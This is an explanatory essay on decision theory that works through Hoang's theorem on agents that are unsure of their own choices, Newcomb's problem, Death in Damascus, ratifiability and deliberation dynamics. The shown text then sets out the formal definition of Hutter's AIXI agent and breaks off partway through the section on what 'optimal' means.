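# AIXI, counterfactual optimality and the assumption that rewards do not depend on what the agent expects itself to do

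## Counterfactual optimality and the two parts of an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected value under the agent's own beliefs. Can a procedure always pick that action, and can an agent expect itself to follow such a procedure? Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proved that some decision problems force any agent that is unsure of its own choice to think it will probably choose badly. He added that the proof does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent (one that acts to collect rewards), because the definition of AIXI rules out such problems.

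An agent could choose an action by listing those available, working out the expected reward of each, and taking the one with the highest figure. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) start from this procedure in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and identify a problem with the second step. A deterministic program will output exactly one action, so rating the others requires describing a world in which the program does something it will not in fact do. Decision theorists disagree about how to construct that world.

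### Credences and expected rewards

A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a statement, given its data. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam, who wants to pass and would also like to have some fun. The table shows how much she values each outcome and, in brackets, her credence in passing or failing if she studies and if she doesn't.

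| | Pass | Fail | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) | 0.1 |
| Don't study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) | −0.6 |

The last column gives the conditional expectation for each row, which is the average of the row's values weighted by the bracketed credences. This is 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 for studying and 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study, given her own credences and values.

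The bracketed numbers are conditional credences. The credence in passing given studying is the credence in "I study and pass" divided by the credence in "I study". If the student is 60% sure that she will study and 54% sure that she will study and pass, her credence in passing given studying is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9. The 60% is a self-prediction, a credence about which action she herself will take, and she has to divide by it in the calculation that is supposed to guide her choice.

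Because studying changes her chance of passing, she can't decide just by comparing the options within each outcome. Going out is better if she passes (5 against 1) and better if she fails (−2 against −8), but it doesn't follow that she should go out. An argument of the same form appears below in a setting where many philosophers think it is sound.

An agent that acts many times needs a rule for choosing its actions, called a policy. A policy gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history, meaning everything the agent has done and received so far. For example, "study if the last mark was poor, otherwise go out" is a simple policy.

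### Emma and Dan

In the student's case, one person both holds the credences and makes the choice. Hoang separates the two jobs. His agent, Alice, has an epistemic system, which forms credences and expectations from its data, and a decision system, which takes in its own data and outputs the action. He calls the epistemic system Emma and the decision system Dan. Alice may be a human being, an algorithm or an institution.

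Emma is a pure Bayesian. Her credence in a theory T, given her data D, follows from the laws of probability and nothing else:

P[T | D] = P[D | T] × P[T] / P[D]

These probabilities measure ignorance, so they make sense even in a deterministic universe. Even if Dan is a fixed program with only one possible output, Emma can be 60% sure what that output will be. It is also plausible for Emma to be unsure about Dan. Hoang's examples include large institutions, which often hire outside auditors to find out how they make their own decisions.

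With the parts separated, Hoang can say what it is for a decision to be good by the agent's own beliefs. His Definition 1 reads, in substance: Emma counterfactually prefers a decision X if, for every alternative decision Y,

E[R | X] ≥ E[R | Y]

Here R is the reward, and E[R | X] is the reward Emma expects given that Dan decides X and given all her other data. An action that passes this test is counterfactually optimal. Ties are allowed, so more than one action can pass.

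Hoang illustrates the definition with the COVID-19 lockdowns. Some observers argued that the economy would have suffered about as much without a lockdown, and that expected welfare, including public health, was at least as high with a lockdown as without one. Some opponents agreed that this was the right comparison but disputed the estimates. Both positions fit the definition because it ranks actions by one party's credences, whether or not those credences are accurate.

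Counterfactual optimality also doesn't depend on how Dan reaches his output. If the student goes to the library because of a coin toss, her action is still counterfactually optimal. This is why Hoang calls counterfactual optimization a property, not an algorithm. Whether an action has this property depends on Emma's credences, what Dan does and the problem they face. One can program Dan to ask Emma for her ranking and choose the top action, but Emma may not be able to count on the result being optimal, because her ranking may change with what she expects Dan to do.

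### Why every action needs some credence

Suppose now that the student is certain she will not study. Her credence in "I study" is 0, and so is her credence in "I study and pass". Her conditional credence in passing given studying is therefore 0 / 0, which is undefined. Her expectation given studying is also undefined, so she cannot compare it with anything. Similarly, if Emma is certain what Dan will do, she cannot rank his options.

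Hoang's Definition 2 removes the problem by assumption. Hoang considers only agents whose Emma has imperfect knowledge of Dan's decision, meaning that she gives a strictly positive probability to each decision he could make. He thinks this assumption is realistic because, even if Emma has inspected Dan carefully and knows exactly what data he will receive, Dan may change slightly before he runs his computation.

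Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, also require the agent's model of the world to give every action a nonzero probability after every history that the model allows. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because the model must then differ from reality somewhere: the agent follows a deterministic policy, but its model treats each of its actions as possible.

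Soares and Fallenstein regard this kind of added uncertainty as only a partial repair. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it took the best action, it should conclude that it had been damaged, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. The added uncertainty gives the best action a conditional expectation, but the damage lowers that expectation, possibly below the poor action's. This is a serious objection to choosing by conditional expectations. It has less force against Hoang's theorem, which concerns whether an agent can rely on meeting the standard, regardless of whether the standard is a good one.

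The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a more radical objection from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent has no credence about what she will do while she is making up her mind. If he was right, the 60% in the student's denominator should not be there. James Joyce replied that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. He granted that one common way of measuring credences, by the bets a person will accept, can fail here, because a bet on your own action gives you a reason to perform it or avoid it. Hoang's division of labour somewhat weakens Levi's objection, since the system that predicts is no longer the system that chooses, but it is unclear whether a human mind can be divided this way.

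### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that made these distinctions matter, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

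| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the world. Write s for the hidden state (here, what the opaque box contains), a for the action and u(a, s) for the payoff. The theory recommends the action with the largest value of

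Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states. Take an agent who is 95% confident in the predictor. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000. Two-boxing has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000. One-boxing wins easily, and it would win with a much worse predictor: at these stakes, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The choice cannot affect a box that the predictor has already filled, so the theory uses the agent's plain credence in each state:

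Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Let q be the agent's credence that the million is there. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The student made the same argument for going out. Hers was a bad argument because studying affected whether she passed, but that objection doesn't apply here, since nothing the agent does now affects what is in the box.

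One-boxers point out that people who take one box almost always leave with a million, while people who take both almost always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers were offered better boxes. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but booking business class doesn't make them rich. Two-boxers also ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will tell you to take both boxes whatever she sees, so you know her advice without hearing it.

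Evidential reasoning looks worse in a case that Everitt and colleagues discuss alongside Newcomb's problem. In an imagined world, a parasite with unpleasant effects also makes its hosts fond of cats. Somebody hands you a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant and harmless, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so by evidential decision theory you should not pet it, even though refusing would only avoid bad news and would not change whether you have the parasite.

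Fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, according to Neal (2026) in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. In a 2009 survey of 931 respondents, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. Neal defends two-boxing for every version of the problem that could be set up with present technology. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, the participant could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Since a simulated choice causes the box to be filled, even causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box.

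### What Hoang means by "counterfactual"

Definition 1 ranks actions by E[R | X], which is ordinary conditioning, the same operation that evidential decision theory uses. Hoang deliberately avoids Judea Pearl's do-operator, which many versions of causal decision theory rely on. The operator works on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To compute P(y | do(x)), one sets the variable to x and deletes every arrow that leads into it. In Newcomb's problem, something about the agent's character influences both the forecast and the choice. Applying the do-operator to the choice deletes the arrow from character to choice, so the choice no longer carries any information about the forecast. Hoang objects that the operator adds to the laws of probability and depends on a causal model of the problem, so an Emma who used it would not be purely Bayesian.

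Many philosophers would not call the result a counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges causal questions on three levels. The lowest is association, or conditioning, P(y | x). The next is intervention, P(y | do(x)). The highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened had X been different, given what did happen. Hoang's quantity belongs on the lowest level.

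Philosophers of language make a related distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates with a standard pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. Hájek (2014) discusses the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's view that we assess "didn't" conditionals by our current conditional credence and "hadn't" conditionals by a different conditional probability. Emma's expectations are of the "didn't" kind, because they concern what is in the box if Dan does take one. Brian Hedden has proposed renaming causal decision theory "counterfactual decision theory", which would apply Hoang's word to the rival approach.

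The difference matters because it determines who needs Definition 2. The evidential formula divides by the agent's credence in her own action, so she must give every action a nonzero credence. The causal formula doesn't divide by this credence, and Joyce has pointed out that causal decision theory can do without probabilities for acts. Because Hoang uses only the laws of probability, Emma's self-prediction enters into every comparison she makes.

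## The proof that no agent can always expect itself to choose well

Emma's ranking of Dan's options depends on how likely she thinks each one is, so anyone who knows those credences can choose rewards that make the likely options bad. Hoang proves his Theorem 1 with a game whose rewards are set this way. For any number n of options, there is a decision problem in which every agent with imperfect knowledge of its own decision assigns probability at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad decision. An action is counterfactually bad if it fails Definition 1, meaning that some alternative has a higher expected reward by Emma's own credences.

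### The game with n boxes

Dan must take one of n closed boxes. Emma assigns credences p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ to his taking each one. These credences add up to 1 because he will take exactly one box, and none is 0 because Emma's knowledge of Dan is imperfect.

Emma is certain that a predictor called Omega has the same data and the same prior (the credences she held before any data) as she does, so Omega can work out all her credences. She is also certain that Omega puts a reward of 1 in the lowest-numbered box to which she gives credence at most 1/n, and leaves the others empty. Such a box always exists, because n credences that were all above 1/n would add up to more than 1.

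Emma can do the same calculation, so she knows which box, say box k, holds the reward. She expects 1 if Dan takes box k and 0 if he takes any other, so only box k is counterfactually optimal. But Omega chose box k because Emma's credence that Dan will take it is at most 1/n. The rest of her credence, at least 1 − 1/n, goes to boxes that she knows are empty.

Suppose there are three boxes, and Emma's credences that Dan will take boxes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Her credence for box 1 is above 1/3, so the reward goes into box 2, and she is 80% sure that Dan will take an empty box. The theorem guarantees only that she is at least 2/3 sure. This lower bound is 0.5 with two boxes and 0.9 with ten. If Emma spreads her credence evenly, she meets the bound exactly.

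Emma can't avoid this result by changing her credences, because the proof uses the ones she holds after she has finished reasoning about where the reward is and what Dan will do. Suppose she concludes that the reward is in box 2 and, because she thinks Dan is competent, raises her credence that he will take box 2 to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.1 each. Omega has the same data and will have worked this out, so the reward is in box 1 instead. The definition of AIXI excludes this game because it does not let the reward for an action depend on how likely the agent thought that action was.

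Switching to causal decision theory doesn't help. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that causal theory differs from evidential theory when an action is good evidence for a result it doesn't help to bring about. In Hoang's game, Emma already knows what is in every box, so both theories give box k a value of 1 and every other box a value of 0.

### An Emma who is only nearly sure of Omega

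Hoang adds that Emma need not be certain about Omega. If she only strongly believes that Omega knows her data and prior, the bound becomes 1 − 1/n − o(1), where o(1) goes to 0 as her confidence approaches 1. He doesn't write out the argument, but it is short if Emma thinks that Dan's choice has no bearing on whether Omega works as described. Let ε be her credence that Omega doesn't work as described, and suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Box k has an expected reward of at least 1 − ε, and every other box has at most ε. As long as ε is below 1/2, box k is still the only good choice, and Emma's credence that Dan will choose it is still at most 1/n.

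The argument needs more care if Dan's choice is evidence about Omega. Say Emma is 99.9% sure of Omega and gives Dan one chance in 10,000 of taking box k. She might think he would take it only if something had broken, Omega included. Given that he takes box k, she then no longer expects a reward there, and another box may have a higher expected reward. This is the cosmic-ray problem of Soares and Fallenstein again. Hoang's bound then requires Emma's doubt about Omega to be small compared with the probability she gives to Dan taking box k, which may itself be tiny.

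### Emma's expectation and Dan's record

The 1 − 1/n is Emma's credence that Dan will choose badly, not the rate at which he does, which could be zero. A repeated version of the game with two boxes, which is not in Hoang's paper, illustrates how much the two can differ.

Emma predicts Dan's choices with Laplace's rule of succession. If he has taken a box m times in t rounds, her credence that he will take it next is (m + 1) / (t + 2). A Bayesian gets this rule by treating Dan as a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. In each round, Omega puts the reward in box 1 if Emma's credence that Dan will take box 1 is at most 1/2, and in box 2 otherwise. Dan asks Emma which box she rates higher and takes it.

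| Round | Emma's credence in box 1 | Emma's credence in box 2 | Box with the reward | Box Dan takes | Emma's credence in that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2 | 2 | 2/5 |

Dan keeps alternating between the boxes and wins every round. Emma's credence in the box he takes never rises above 1/2. Over 100 rounds, her credences that he will win add up to about 49, but he wins 100 times.

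Her pessimism would be accurate if Dan took box 1 every time, because he would win the first round and lose all the others. By the tenth round Emma would be 10/11 sure that he was about to take box 1, so the reward would be in box 2.

A cleverer Emma would not do better, even though Laplace's rule is a poor way to predict someone who alternates. Suppose that after 1, 2, 1, 2 she notices the pattern and becomes 90% sure that box 1 comes next. Omega then puts the reward in box 2, Emma rates box 2 best, and Dan takes that box, so her reliance on the pattern breaks it.

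The trouble is that Emma can't consistently be sure that Dan optimises. Let p be her credence in "box 1".

- If p is at most 1/2, the reward is in box 1. A Dan who optimises will take box 1, so p should be 1.
- If p is above 1/2, the reward is in box 2. A Dan who optimises will take box 2, so p should be 0.

No value of p is consistent, even if Emma expects Dan to make a few mistakes. If she thinks he finds the reward 90% of the time, p must be 0.9 when it is at most 1/2 and 0.1 when it is above 1/2, and both are impossible. Her credences are consistent only if she thinks he finds the reward at most half the time, which is the theorem's bound for two boxes.

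### Whether optimization can be an algorithm

Hoang takes the theorem to show that no decision algorithm is always counterfactually optimal, and that a good one is at best often optimal. The repeated game supports part of this. "Ask Emma and take the box she rates best" is an algorithm, and its output is counterfactually optimal in every round. The same would hold in any problem with finitely many options, provided Dan reads Emma's final ranking correctly. The theorem therefore shows only that an agent can't always count on its algorithm to choose well, not that every algorithm sometimes chooses badly.

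However, Dan's algorithm works only because Emma is wrong about him. If someone convinced her that he always takes the box she rates best, she would have no consistent credences, and Dan would have no ranking to consult. So whether he can follow the algorithm depends on what Emma believes about it, which supports Hoang's view.

If optimality can't define a good decision algorithm, something else must. Hoang compares this problem to the no-free-lunch theorems about machine learning, which suggest that no single property distinguishes good learning algorithms. People defend Bayesian reasoning by pointing to several desirable properties, such as protection against sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, and some of these properties are unique to it. He suggests that decision theorists might likewise look for properties that only a certain family of decision algorithms can have, but he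 leaves the search to others.

### Death in Damascus

Decision theorists had been arguing about choices that undermine themselves since at least 1978, when Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the story of the man who met Death in Damascus. Armendt (2019) quotes their version in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Death looks surprised to see the man and says that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

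Death works from an appointment book, which he writes weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if the book lists the city he is in, and otherwise lives. Suppose the man knows this and follows causal decision theory. If he thinks the book probably lists Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book lists Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus. Once he expects to stay, Aleppo looks better again.

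This resembles Emma's trouble with the two boxes, but Death in Damascus doesn't stop the man from expecting to choose well by Hoang's standard. Suppose Death's predictions are right 95% of the time for either city. The man's chance of surviving is then 5% given that he goes to Aleppo and 5% given that he stays in Damascus. Unlike Hoang's game, this case has a tie, and Definition 1 allows ties, so both choices are counterfactually optimal. His epistemic system can therefore be certain that he will choose well by that standard, although he will probably die.

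The difference comes from what the predictor tracks. Death's book tracks what the man does, so each choice is evidence about where Death will be. The contents of Omega's boxes depend on what Emma expects Dan to do, and she already knows her own expectations, so Dan's choice gives her no further evidence about where the reward is.

### Ratifiable choices

In 1983 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed testing choices like these for ratifiability. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz defines a ratifiable act as one that maximises expected utility conditional on being chosen. Once you have settled on such an act, no other act looks better.

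Jeffrey wanted to reconcile evidential decision theory with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If you have decided to take only the opaque box, the million is probably in it, but taking both boxes would still get you $1,000 more, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, the opaque box is probably empty, and you would get $1,000 less by taking it alone, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

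In the Damascus case, neither choice of city is ratifiable. If the man has settled on Aleppo, Death is probably there, so Damascus looks safer, and the reverse holds if he has settled on Damascus. Armendt reports Harper's suggestion that the man could toss a coin, since a 50–50 mixture of the two acts is ratifiable. Armendt also mentions the philosopher Paul Weirich's variant, in which Death notices any use of a coin and comes for the man wherever he is.

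None of the choices in Hoang's game is ratifiable either. If Emma becomes nearly certain that Dan will take a particular box, her credence is above 1/n, so that box is empty. Jeffrey's test correctly detects the instability, but Dan can't use it to decide which box to take.

### Deliberation that settles on intermediate credences

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly revises her credences about which action she will take. When an action looks better than her current position, she becomes somewhat more confident that she will do it, but not certain. She then updates her beliefs about the world and compares the actions again, repeating these steps until her credences stop changing and she is in a deliberational equilibrium.

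*Deliberation Dynamics*, a web page that simulates the process, uses a rule called Nash dynamics. Let U(A) be the expected utility of action A, and let V be the average of these utilities, weighted by the agent's present credences in her actions. An action attracts her by the amount it exceeds that average:

C(A) = U(A) − V if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Her new credence in A is

(c × P(A) + C(A)) / (c + ΣC)

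where P(A) is her old credence, ΣC is the sum of C over all the actions, and the constant c sets how slowly she moves.

The table shows this rule applied to both problems, with c = 1 and a starting credence of 0.20. In the Damascus case, Death always predicts correctly, and survival is worth 1 and death 0. For Hoang's game, we assume that Emma can revise her credence in Dan's choice in the same way.

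| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus: credence in going to Aleppo | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoang's game: credence in taking box 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The man in Damascus approaches a credence of 1/2, where the cities look equally good and he has no reason to move further. Emma's credence ends up swinging between about 0.62 and 0.38 forever. A larger c makes the swings smaller but doesn't stop them. Even at exactly 1/2 she knows that the reward is in box 1, so the rule makes her more confident that Dan will take it.

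In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) builds a decision theory on Skyrms's work because he thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. In his example, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he survives and −100 if he dies, and not pressing is worth 0. He is 1% confident that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. However, he thinks that 90% of the people who would press such a button are psychopaths. Once he is sure that he will press it, the expected utility drops to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets his decision before carrying it out.

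Arntzenius has Johnny raise his credence in pressing a little at a time. He stops when he is about 9% confident that he is a psychopath, because pressing is then worth the same as not pressing. That corresponds to a credence of about 10% that he will press. (Arntzenius prints −80 for the utility above and slightly different credences at the end, but his own payoffs give these figures.)

Arntzenius's theory doesn't specify what Johnny should then do. It evaluates the credences an agent ends up with, not her actions, which Arntzenius admits is "odd, to say the least". *Dicing with death*, which discusses a related Damascus case, points out that something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Schwarz wants decision theory to also give instructions for building an ideal agent, and such an agent has to do something. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that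 in many of these cases the proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly.

### Why a reward that jumps is different

Even someone who accepts the theory needs a guarantee that deliberation can stop at an equilibrium, where a further step would leave the agent's credences unchanged. *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) reports that Skyrms proved there is an equilibrium whenever the feedback from the agent's credences to her beliefs about the world is continuous, with no sudden jumps. Arntzenius derives a similar result from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. With two actions, the result can be shown on a square graph, with the agent's credence in box 1 before a step of deliberation on the horizontal axis and her credence after it on the vertical axis. An equilibrium is a point where the curve meets the diagonal, and an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge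 must meet the diagonal somewhere.

The curve for Hoang's game jumps over the diagonal without touching it. With c = 1, a credence of exactly 1/2 leads to a new credence of 2/3, and a credence just above 1/2 leads to one just above 1/3. So the replies of Skyrms and Arntzenius don't answer Hoang's case as he states it.

In a footnote to *No Regrets*, Arntzenius grants that he can't guarantee an equilibrium if a predictor responds discontinuously to the agent's credences. He thinks we can rule out such predictors, because the laws of physics are very plausibly continuous and no continuous physical system could behave like that. In another footnote, he observes that evidential decision theory can also produce regret if deliberation changes the agent's conditional credences. Deliberation does change them in Hoang's game, where Emma's expected reward given box 1 is 1 if her credence that she will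 choose that box is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher.

A jump in the reward rule doesn't always prevent Emma from expecting Dan to choose well. Hoang considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega puts the large reward in the opaque box if and only if its credence in one-boxing is at least 1/2. Emma has all of Omega's data, so she can work out what is in the box. Taking both boxes gives a larger reward whatever the opaque box contains, and she can be almost sure that Dan will take both and be right to. The boxes in Theorem 1 are different because the jump also reverses which action is best.

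If Arntzenius is right about physics, a steep slope should replace the jump. The probability that Omega puts the reward in box 1 then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as Emma's credence in box 1 rises from 0.49 to 0.51. At a credence of exactly 1/2, each box has an expected reward of 1/2. Both are counterfactually optimal, so Emma gives no probability to a bad choice. She can even be sure that Dan optimises, if she also knows that he breaks ties with a fair coin. Hoang's theorem therefore no longer holds for every agent.

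But the result still holds for nearly every agent. If Emma's credence in box 1 is 0.495, she expects 0.75 from box 1 and 0.25 from box 2, and she is 50.5% sure that Dan will take box 2. The man in Damascus can reach the balance point by deliberating, because his credences are part of how he makes up his mind. Emma only forecasts what Dan will do, so her credence comes from her prior and her data about him, and she can't choose to make it 1/2. Continuity guarantees that a balance point exists, but not that her forecast will match it.

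If one keeps the jump, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz lists several things one might say about such problems, but isn't sure which is right: every option is forbidden, decision theory gives no advice, it is indeterminate what the agent may do, or some backup rule takes over. His examples are versions of Death in Damascus, where it is hard to say what the man should do. Hoang's game is different because Dan should clearly take the box with the reward, and Emma knows which box that is, but she can't be confident that he will take it.

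## How AIXI is defined and in what sense it is optimal

AIXI has no credences about its own actions for a predictor like Omega to use, because its definition compares actions without assigning them probabilities. Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He developed the theory in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and in a 2024 textbook with co-authors.

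The 2000 paper combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its surroundings. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, first published in 1964, predicts the next item in a sequence when those probabilities are unknown. AIXI plans using sequential decision theory, with a version of Solomonoff's probabilities in place of the true ones. Hutter wrote the name as AIξ, and explained in a footnote that it should be pronounced "aixi", without the Greek letter.

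### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each time step t, AIXI outputs an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which contains an observation and a reward rₜ. The history is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… up to the present. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m steps.

Hutter uses a series of chess games to explain why the sum matters. Each step is one move, and the agent gets a reward only when it wins a game. An agent that cared only about the next reward would play very badly, since almost every move earns nothing.

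In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory). The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a working tape that the other can't read, so the environment receives the agent's actions but not the calculations behind them.

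AIXI learns which rules could have produced everything it has seen so far. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead learn by trial what each action does in each state, which assumes that the agent keeps returning to a manageable number of states. Hutter doesn't make this assumption. As he puts it, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" The environment's reply can depend on the entire history, and no history ever repeats, so AIXI can't learn by averaging over earlier visits to the same state.

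### Environments that take actions as input

An environment is a rule of this kind. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write it as

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

which is the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. They warn that this is not a conditional probability, although it looks like one. Unlike the student's credence in passing given studying, it involves no division by the probability of the action, because ν doesn't assign probabilities to actions at all. It resembles a price list, which gives the cost of ten apples whether or not anybody is going to buy ten.

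AIXI's class contains every environment that is a "lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure". The term has three parts:

- *Chronological* means that a percept can't depend on later actions. The percept at step 5 may depend on the first five actions but not on the sixth.
- *Semimeasure* means that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. If a reward of 1 has probability 0.7 and a reward of 0 has probability 0.2, there is a 0.1 chance that no percept ever arrives. One can think of this as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter say that nothing hinges on the interpretation.
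- *Lower semicomputable* means that some program can approach the probability from below with better and better estimates, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it. The program might print 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.49, without ever indicating how far it still has to go.

The class of environments allows probabilities that sum to less than one and that a program need only approximate from below. Allowing only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate exactly would be simpler, but it would require identifying the programs that stop replying at some point and run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Hutter proves that a program can list all the environments in the larger class, which includes every computable one. If a computer could in principle simulate physics, the class also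 includes the real world as seen through the agent's percepts.

### The universal mixture

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over all of them. The result is the universal mixture, written ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over every environment in the class, and w(ν) is the weight of ν before the agent has seen anything. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024, and one with an 11-bit program gets half as much. Hutter traces this idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, Ockham's preference for simple explanations, and Bayes's rule for updating.

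Another way to construct the mixture is to feed random coin flips into a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's programs. The flips produce a particular program of length l with probability 2^(−l). The probability that the machine outputs the percepts e₁ to eₜ in response to the actions a₁ to aₜ then matches the weighted sum up to a constant factor.

As the history grows, each environment's weight changes in proportion to the probability that environment gave to the percepts received. For deterministic environments, this amounts to elimination, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by discarding programs once they contradict the history. Actions are only inputs to this calculation, so the percept that follows an action is evidence about the environment, but the agent's choice of that action is not.

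Because every environment has a positive weight, the mixture's predictions eventually become accurate for the actions the agent takes. Let μ be the true environment, and suppose that it is computable. At each step, compare the probability that ξ gave to the percept that arrived with the probability that μ gave it, and square the difference. Hutter proves that the expected total of these squares, over all steps, is at most

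½ × ln 2 × K(μ)

plus a constant. This is about 0.35 for each bit of the environment's shortest program. A total that stays finite over infinitely many steps means that the differences must shrink to zero.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Given the history before step t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

"Argmax" means the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. Each "max" is taken over the possible next actions, and each Σ sums over the possible next percepts. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action. One evaluates the expression from the right, finding first the best final action for every possible history up to the last step, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. If two actions tie for the highest value, AIXI may take either.

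Suppose an agent lives for two steps, chooses L or R at each, and can be in one of only two environments. Environment 1 gives a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R, and has weight 2/3. Environment 2 gives 0 for L and 1 for R, and has weight 1/3. (AIXI's class of environments is infinite, but its weights for these two would have this ratio if the program for environment 1 were one bit shorter than the program for environment 2.) The agent can tell from the first reward which environment it is in, so its second choice is always right.

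| First action | Environment | Weight | First reward | Best second action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | L | 2 |
| L | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | R | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | L | 1 |
| R | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | R | 2 |

Starting with L gives an expected total reward of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. Starting with R gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, so the agent starts with L. If it had to commit to both actions in advance, its best choice would be L twice, which gives 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. Seeing the first reward before choosing the second action adds the other 1/3.

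The calculation never uses the probability that the agent will choose L. The agent is certain to choose L, because the formula picks it, but the rows for R are still well defined. AIXI therefore doesn't need Hoang's assumption that the agent is unsure of its own choice. The lack of self-prediction also excludes Omega from AIXI's class of environments, because an environment's only inputs are actions and earlier percepts. A reward that depended on the agent's credence in its own action would need another input.

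### What "optimal" means here

Write V(π, ν) for the expected total reward of a policy π in an environment ν. A policy's value in the universal mixture is the weighted sum of its values in all the environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

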